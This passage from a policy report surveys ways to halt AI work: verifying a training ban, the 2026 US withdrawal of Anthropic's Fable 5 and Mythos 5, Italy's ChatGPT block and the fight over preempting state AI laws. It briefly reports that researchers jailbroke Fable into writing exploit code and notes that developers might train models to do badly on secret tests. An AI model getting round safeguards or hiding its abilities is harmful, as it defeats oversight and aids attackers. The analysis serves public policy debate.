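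| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less cooperative or more divided world |
| Reversible | Ways of defeating chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspection; their unwillingness to punish breaches |

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help somebody build or become one that does.

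Barnett gives no dates and thinks there may be no clear warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can predict exactly which abilities a model will gain from training. But some of these changes are well under way. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and leading companies keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites. Automated research may be the most urgent change, since Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code.

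The case that verification can work rests mainly on the physical size of large training runs. Frontier models still need thousands of chips, and a few companies make those chips. Inspectors could use whistleblowers and intelligence as well as evidence from buildings and records. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Checks also need not be perfect. In Gan's game between two countries, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating.

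Secret data centres are the main reason for doubt, and Scher calls them the most difficult challenge. A government could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. The Chemical Weapons Convention has long allowed inspections of any site at short notice, but no country has ever requested one, so a strong legal power to inspect may achieve little. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

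On this evidence, governments could probably verify a ban on very large training runs if it began soon and lasted a few years. A longer ban would also have to limit research, and the methods for verifying limits on research are much weaker.

Barnett recommends several steps governments could take without committing to a pause. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also limit the spread of chipmaking equipment and pay for research on monitoring. These measures would cost buyers and chipmakers some money, but far less than a halt to AI development would. They would be much harder to introduce after the chips had spread.

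## Ordering a stop by law

Public authorities have ordered several stops on AI, often under laws written for other purposes. The one that affected the most people was probably in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) treats the system that has developed since then as licensing in practice. The public still does not know which models the system covers, who has seen its rules, or whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

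### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed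 only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed online, and it could still train new ones.

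In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw of this kind, no frontier company could release anything new. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

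#### The power that Commerce used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control what American companies send abroad. The department can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one covered every foreign national. It was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

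Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its legal basis looked weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also applied to people from everywhere else, and it included no explanation of how either model served military intelligence. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

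The harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The argument over Fable runs roughly as follows:

1. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it.
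2. Commerce could reply that answers give the technology away indirectly. By asking a model a huge number of questions, a competitor can use the answers to train a model of its own. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.
3. But the rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from this kind of export. Engineers can work backwards from object code to the source code, slowly and imperfectly. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

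Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis the government could use. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be a controlled export. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

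No court settled the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June because its Canadian teams had lost access. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter again, to Anthropic or to anyone else. The next letter might not take a model offline for everyone, because Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer.

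#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extremely strong.

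Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that only partly works will still produce nothing dangerous. The fix, a new classifier, blocks even more of them, including ordinary requests to write or debug code. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

The public was probably not much safer in return. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the code that had caused the alarm. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to play down the flaw. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which makes little sense if the danger was as grave as Sacks said. The Defense Department was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time over the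 department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge.

Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, takes the episode as evidence that halts do not work because knowledge has already spread. That is right about this particular flaw, but the argument applies less to a halt that covers every frontier developer, because the knowledge was within reach of models that nobody had halted.

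On 26 June the government let a group of vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A day later Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after losing it.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks, the techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

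- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

A regulator could use such a score to decide when to withdraw a model and when to let it return. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. The companies should not choose the score that triggers a withdrawal, because they would then be deciding when to recall their own products.

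### Voluntary testing and the threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before their release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

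Section 3 of the order disclaims any mandatory licence for new models. The June letter didn't formally contradict this, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. But a company deciding whether to volunteer now knows that the government can take its model off the market within hours. Volunteering doesn't guarantee that this won't happen, since Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and spent weeks testing the safeguards with officials.

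OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. The government had delayed the open launch by almost two weeks without issuing an order. Conner, who also wrote that article, thinks OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic. This is likely, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

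The White House said in early August that it had finished the testing framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

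Outsiders have since learned little more. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described this as a very partial disclosure. In November the administration refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is meant to be independent, to report informally to a White House office.

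Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who gets a model early, how long a review may take or how a company can challenge the result. Conner points out that under secret rules an administration could give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Nobody has shown that this has happened, though people outside the government couldn't rule it out.

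Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional veto. Members of Congress have introduced two early attempts at such a law, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* complains that the administration governs by broad discretion and bypasses the ordinary rules, and a statute would also answer that complaint.

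### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had used an existing law in much the same way three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 it used its emergency powers under European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had not told people about it. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

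The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order less than two weeks later and set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had explained how it used personal data in training and given Europeans a form to object to this use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. The Garante had wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI said this was not technically possible and offered to delete the information instead.

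In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the change in Italy after the block with the change in other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggested that many Italians had got round the block.

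The recovery fits that explanation, but the search and Tor figures cover the whole country, so they cannot show that the programmers themselves bypassed the block. The fall in output is also less certain than it looks, because the same economists found a mixed effect in a larger 2024 study of over 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones completed less of their routine work.

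### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known people. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020. Opponents worried about mass surveillance and about mistaken matches, which were more common for darker-skinned people.

Amazon joined them in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It suspended police use of its own software, Rekognition, for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice. Five of these halts ended, or failed to end, in different ways:

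| Halt | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, all city departments | 2019 | A ban with no end date |
| California, police body cameras | January 2020 | Expired after three years, as the law provided |
| Amazon, sales to police | June 2020 | Extended indefinitely after one year |
| New Orleans, police | December 2020 | The city council allowed use for violent crimes in July 2022 |
| Virginia, local police | July 2021 | The state allowed use under new rules a year later |

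Virginia came closest to using its halt as planned. Its law barred local police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorised it. The legislature later did so, on the condition that the software be at least 98% accurate for every demographic group in a federal test. New Orleans officials reversed their ban largely because violent crime had risen. California's halt expired without a replacement, so police could again use the software on body cameras whether or not it had improved.

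*The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around the bans by asking other police forces to run searches for them. Police could also get around Amazon's decision by buying from other companies.

### New data centres and a lawsuit in San Francisco

Halting data centre construction is a slower way to restrain AI, because it has an effect only when developers run short of computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, arguing that democracy needed a chance to catch up with the technology. Most local halts have narrower aims. Councils can impose them under their ordinary planning powers, usually to gain time to write rules on water, noise and electricity. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year halt on data centre approvals in August 2025 after residents objected to a large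 project near the city's wells.

A local halt probably moves construction elsewhere more than it slows AI. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and began again in 2022 with stricter efficiency standards. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia.

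A national halt in the United States would be harder to avoid, and unlike a pause in training, it would not leave a growing overhang of chips. But developers could still train on the chips they have, put newer chips into existing buildings, finish projects already under way and build abroad. The halt would therefore do very little to stop a dangerous model within the next year.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026 seeks to block further frontier development. Unlike the companies' voluntary promises, an injunction would be enforceable, because a judge can punish a party that disobeys. But it would generally bind only the companies in the case, so their competitors elsewhere could carry on. The judge would also have to define frontier development precisely enough for the companies to know what to stop, and decide what evidence would justify lifting the order.

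### Speed, leakage and an exit condition

The Commerce Department and the Garante could act within a day or so because each was dealing with a single company that ran its model on servers it controlled. If Anthropic or OpenAI had released the weights for download, neither order could have recalled the copies. An emergency power to withdraw models is therefore most useful against companies that keep their weights private, and does little about open models.

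People got around most of these stops by turning to something the order didn't cover, such as another police force, a foreign internet connection or a building site across the border. A wider order leaves fewer alternatives but disrupts more people. The June letter cut off every user of two models but didn't restrict any competing models. A better order would have covered every model with the dangerous capability and allowed harmless uses.

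Speed also makes it harder to set an exit condition, because officials may have to act before they know what would fix the problem. In the Italian case, the Garante stopped the processing first and within two weeks published what OpenAI had to do and by when. A law on emergency withdrawals could likewise make an order lapse after fourteen days unless the authority had published the danger it saw and the test the model had to pass. Where publishing the details would help attackers, a court could examine them in private.

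## Reading a moratorium on state AI laws

Since May 2025, the federal government has repeatedly tried to stop American states from regulating AI, whereas in most of the cases above a public authority stopped a company. Each proposal would forbid a different set of state laws, and Congress had passed none of them by December 2026.

### Preemption with and without a federal rule

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject even if it makes no rules of its own. Lawyers call both preemption, but the second kind can leave the public with neither state nor federal rules on that subject to protect them.

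Take the duty to report accidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A federal draft of June 2026 would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ordinary deadline in New York would then depend on the kind of preemption Congress chose:

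- If the federal rule is a floor, states may be stricter, and the deadline stays at 72 hours.
- If the federal rule is a ceiling, the deadline becomes 15 days.
- If Congress freezes state law and makes no rule, developers have no duty to report until the freeze ends.

A president cannot impose a moratorium on state AI laws alone, because an executive order directs federal officials and does not repeal state law. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers that Congress has given it.

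### The House text of May 2025

The ten-year freeze first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Tech Policy Press lists it under a section on modernising federal computer systems. A budget bill was practical for Republicans because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But every clause of a budget bill has to concern federal spending or revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, was unsure that the freeze would get through.

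The House narrowed the clause before passing the bill by 215 votes to 214. The new wording covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this would let states keep enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the whole moratorium, but the Rules Committee blocked her.

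Under the final wording, no state, city or county could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the moratorium's enactment. States and localities could still have passed such laws and waited until 2035 to enforce them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* calls this unlikely, since legislators have little reason to adopt a law that nobody can enforce.

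The definitions made the freeze much wider than a reader might expect. An "automated decision system" meant any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. That could include credit scoring, programs that rank job applicants, or software that chooses what people see on social media.

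Four kinds of state law would have escaped:

- laws whose main purpose is to help people adopt AI, for example by speeding up permits
- requirements that federal law itself imposes
- generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology
- provisions that carry criminal penalties

The exception for generally applicable laws would have largely determined which laws states could still enforce. The more precisely a law described a problem with AI, the more likely the moratorium was to block it. If an employer used software to discriminate, a state could still have applied its ordinary discrimination law. But in 2024 Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to address AI in hiring explicitly and to make employers tell their employees when they use it. Illinois would probably have lost the power to enforce that amendment.

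### What the freeze would have voided

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025) applies the moratorium's wording to 16 state laws. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for rules on AI and opposed the moratorium.

| Chance of being void | State laws |
|---|---|
| Likely (6) | Two Illinois laws on AI in hiring; Utah's on telling consumers they are dealing with AI; California's on marking AI-made content and on disclosing training data; Colorado's on high-risk AI systems |
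| Possible (8) | Children's use of social media in New York, Connecticut and Utah; data privacy in Texas; facial recognition by officials in Maine; political advertising in Wisconsin; deepfakes in Virginia; copies of people's voices and likenesses in Tennessee |
| Unlikely (2) | California's and New Hampshire's rules for their own agencies' use of AI |

California and New Hampshire would probably have kept their rules for state agencies because those rules do not regulate interstate commerce. Most of the middle group would have ended up in court. Tennessee, for instance, could have argued that its amendment only closed a loophole in an old law on people's likenesses. Haykel could not predict whether judges would consider the amendment alone or the whole law.

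Haykel doubts that the drafters meant the freeze to cover the laws on children and social media, but finds that the plain meaning of the definitions arguably covers them. Republicans were the lead sponsors of five of the 16 laws, which helps explain why the freeze met opposition in their party too.

Haykel picked the laws as case studies, so six out of 16 is not an estimate of the share of state AI laws the freeze would have voided. Supporters of a uniform rule cited about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities, a figure that the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* repeats. That count includes pending bills, many of which never become law. According to PolitiFact, most of the bills that had passed concerned particular uses of AI, such as health care, policing, employment and elections.

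Haykel accepts that one national standard would spare small companies the cost of following many different laws, but objects that the House text contained no such standard. The text would have removed the state rules and let Congress go ten years without replacing them.

### The Senate's "temporary pause"

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the freeze in June 2025 to fit the budget rules. His version called it a "temporary pause" and tied it to the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which has about $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. To receive that money, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

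The condition formally gave states a choice, but a poor state with many unconnected households could hardly have afforded to refuse. Cruz later said it would apply only to $500 million of new money, about $10 million a state. California might well have given up that much to keep its laws. Democrats argued that the wording still put the rest of a state's broadband grant at risk. Haykel also noticed that the Senate text no longer included the exception for criminal penalties.

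On 29 June Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had passed the law protecting singers' voices. The compromise cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's safety online and on people's names and likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Any company facing such a law could have claimed that the burden was undue, so the exemption might have protected very little. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

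Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin makes the idea look more unpopular than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, and several senators who voted with him later supported other forms of preemption.

#### Supporters and opponents in 2025

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a freeze that summer. Their main argument was that a company cannot sensibly build a different model for every state. Moreno made a constitutional version of this argument to Fortune, saying that regulating interstate commerce is the federal government's job.

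State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states followed. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to drop the pause from a bill they otherwise supported.

Anthropic disagreed with the other large developers. In a *New York Times* article that June, Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology. He objected to freezing state laws without a federal standard in their place. He proposed a federal requirement to publish safety policies and test results, and accepted that it could then replace state laws.

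### The defence bill and the political money

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, looked for a way to add preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote against. Trump publicly urged Congress to do it. Thirty-six attorneys general and several Republican governors, including Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed the plan. The leaders dropped it in early December without having published a text that their own party would accept.

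By then both sides were raising money for the 2026 elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. It backs candidates who favour a single national standard and attacks some who have written state AI laws. ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart started a rival network called Public First. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

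### The executive order of December 2025

Having failed twice in Congress, the administration turned to powers it already had. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It gave federal officials five tasks:

1. The attorney general forms a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state AI laws. States that have them cannot receive BEAD money beyond what they need to build their networks.
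3. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that affect what AI models tell people.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones.
5. White House advisers draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, but leave alone some subjects, such as child safety.

Only the broadband condition resembles the Senate's pause, and the order set no time limit on it. The rest of the order relies on lawsuits and legal opinions, which can succeed only if courts agree. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

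The FTC carried out its task on 1 July 2026 by asking for comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC's theory is that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a state law such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. No court has yet ruled on the theory, but legal pressure can have an effect before any ruling. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

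### Two plans in March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework was still an improvement on the 2025 House text, because the administration now accepted that some federal standard should exist.

Blackburn, who had helped end the 2025 freeze, published her own bill that month. It would limit state regulation of AI development but preserve some of the states' consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's report, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The bill was at least partly consistent with her earlier position. In July 2025 she had said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed federal protections, and the bill, which runs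 to at least 17 titles, includes some.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 freeze. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted more oversight of AI. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

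The states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The audits would start within a year of enactment and recur every six months. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

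Much of this came from the states. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from the law on frontier developers that California passed in September 2025. If the House freeze had survived, nobody could have enforced that law.

Bullock expects the federal version to work better. Illinois also requires audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state cannot write detailed rules for the audits. That would give auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department license auditors, set standards for conflicts of interest, and set a minimum quality for safety plans. California cannot set such a minimum, so xAI was able to comply with the state's law by publishing a plan that Bullock calls barebones.

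#### Where development ends and use begins

The draft's freeze covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate how people offer and use AI after deployment, and generally applicable laws would still apply.

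*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft is meant to preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on marking AI-made content, and to "federalize" the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between preempting and federalizing, so all of these laws would stop applying in the same way.

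Bullock thinks courts would go further than Trahan's list, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Under federal law, only the federal government can regulate slaughterhouses. California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. A state that regulates chatbots for children could face the same problem. If a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court may treat the law as a rule about development, even if the legislature called it something else.

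On that reading, the freeze would almost certainly cover Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's new AI law. It might also cover Idaho's chatbot law and similar ones. Nobody can be sure, because no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Obernolte and Trahan could have removed most of the doubt by listing the subjects they wanted to preempt.

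#### Opposition to the draft

ARI was running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Carson called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum set by Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democrats' commission on AI also rejected the draft.

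Bullock thinks the federal rules would be a good exchange for the three state laws on frontier developers, since they cover the same ground and would probably work better. Bullock's more specific objection is that the freeze would also stop states from passing new laws on development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI may be far more dangerous and voters may demand more. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the 2026 rules could stay in place for years.

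The three-year limit partly addresses this, because the states would get their powers back automatically if Congress did nothing. That gives the companies a reason to want a new federal law before then. But three years is a long time in AI, and the federal audits might not begin for up to a year.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The same six members introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, in the week that OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited that breach as an example of what companies should have to report. The new bill keeps the audits and narrows the preemption to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they handle those risks, and incident reports. It expressly protects state laws on minors, the use of AI by businesses and consumers, and the states' own purchases.

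California's law on training data would probably survive this version because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Texas's ban on systems that produce child abuse material would probably survive as a protection for minors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at the three state laws on frontier developers and closely related laws. This is close to the exchange Bullock recommended.

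The wording is still open to dispute. Section 9 of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means later than the federal act, California could keep enforcing its 2025 law, which is plainly not what the sponsors want. ARI worries that courts would instead read the clause too broadly and apply it to ordinary safety rules for patients and consumers.

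The sponsors narrowed the preemption but removed its end date. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that this would restrict the states permanently, and that preemption would start at once while the audit system took years to build. The bill's deadlines support the point about timing. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules for auditors, and the largest developers would have a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one was licensed. Even if the department licensed an auditor on the day it finished the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months before hiring one.

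The table applies the five questions to the three House texts.

| | House text, May 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Enforcing almost any law specific to AI | Making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development | Making or enforcing new duties for developers on three subjects |
| Who is bound? | States and local governments | States | States and local governments |
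| How would anyone see and answer a breach? | State laws are public, and companies can ask a court to block them | The same | The same |
| What is the time for? | Nothing in the text | Federal audits, starting within a year, and a review of the law by Congress | Federal rules replace the state ones for good |
| What ends the stop? | Ten years pass | Three years pass | Only a new act of Congress |

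A breach is much easier to detect here than in a developer pause, because a state cannot enforce a law in secret. Deciding what counts as a breach is harder, and all three texts leave that to the courts.

The preemption in the FRONTIER Act is not a moratorium, because it has no end date. The bill does set time limits on orders that stop a company's work. Section 8 would let the Commerce Department suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, and a final one after 90 days unless the department renewed it on fresh findings. The department would have to state in each order the conditions for lifting it. The sponsors could have limited preemption in a similar way, for example by letting it lapse if the audits had not begun within two years.

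### After the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, no federal law had frozen or replaced state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the elections could bring a federal standard but expects them to leave the patchwork of state laws in place.

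Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Trahan has already moved in their direction. On 19 November she published a summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal act does and would lose only weaker ones. This would no longer be a freeze, and it would give companies less of the uniformity they have sought since 2025.

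A floor works well when rules differ only in degree, since a 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. It is harder to apply when rules differ in kind. Illinois, for example, requires audits of more developers than the FRONTIER Act's most demanding tier would cover, but it does not license the auditors. People could reasonably disagree about which system protects the public more, so the bill would need to specify who decides.

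Trump can veto a bill that leaves the states so much freedom, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Until he and Congress agree on a bill, the states can keep passing and enforcing AI laws, and the administration can keep challenging those laws in court and withholding broadband money.

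## Postponing AI rules already passed

The proposals in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws. A legislature can also delay its own law by moving the date its duties start. The European Union did this in July 2026, six days before most of its rules on high-risk AI were due to apply. Colorado postponed its AI Act, then replaced it before it took effect.

### The campaign for a "clock-stop"

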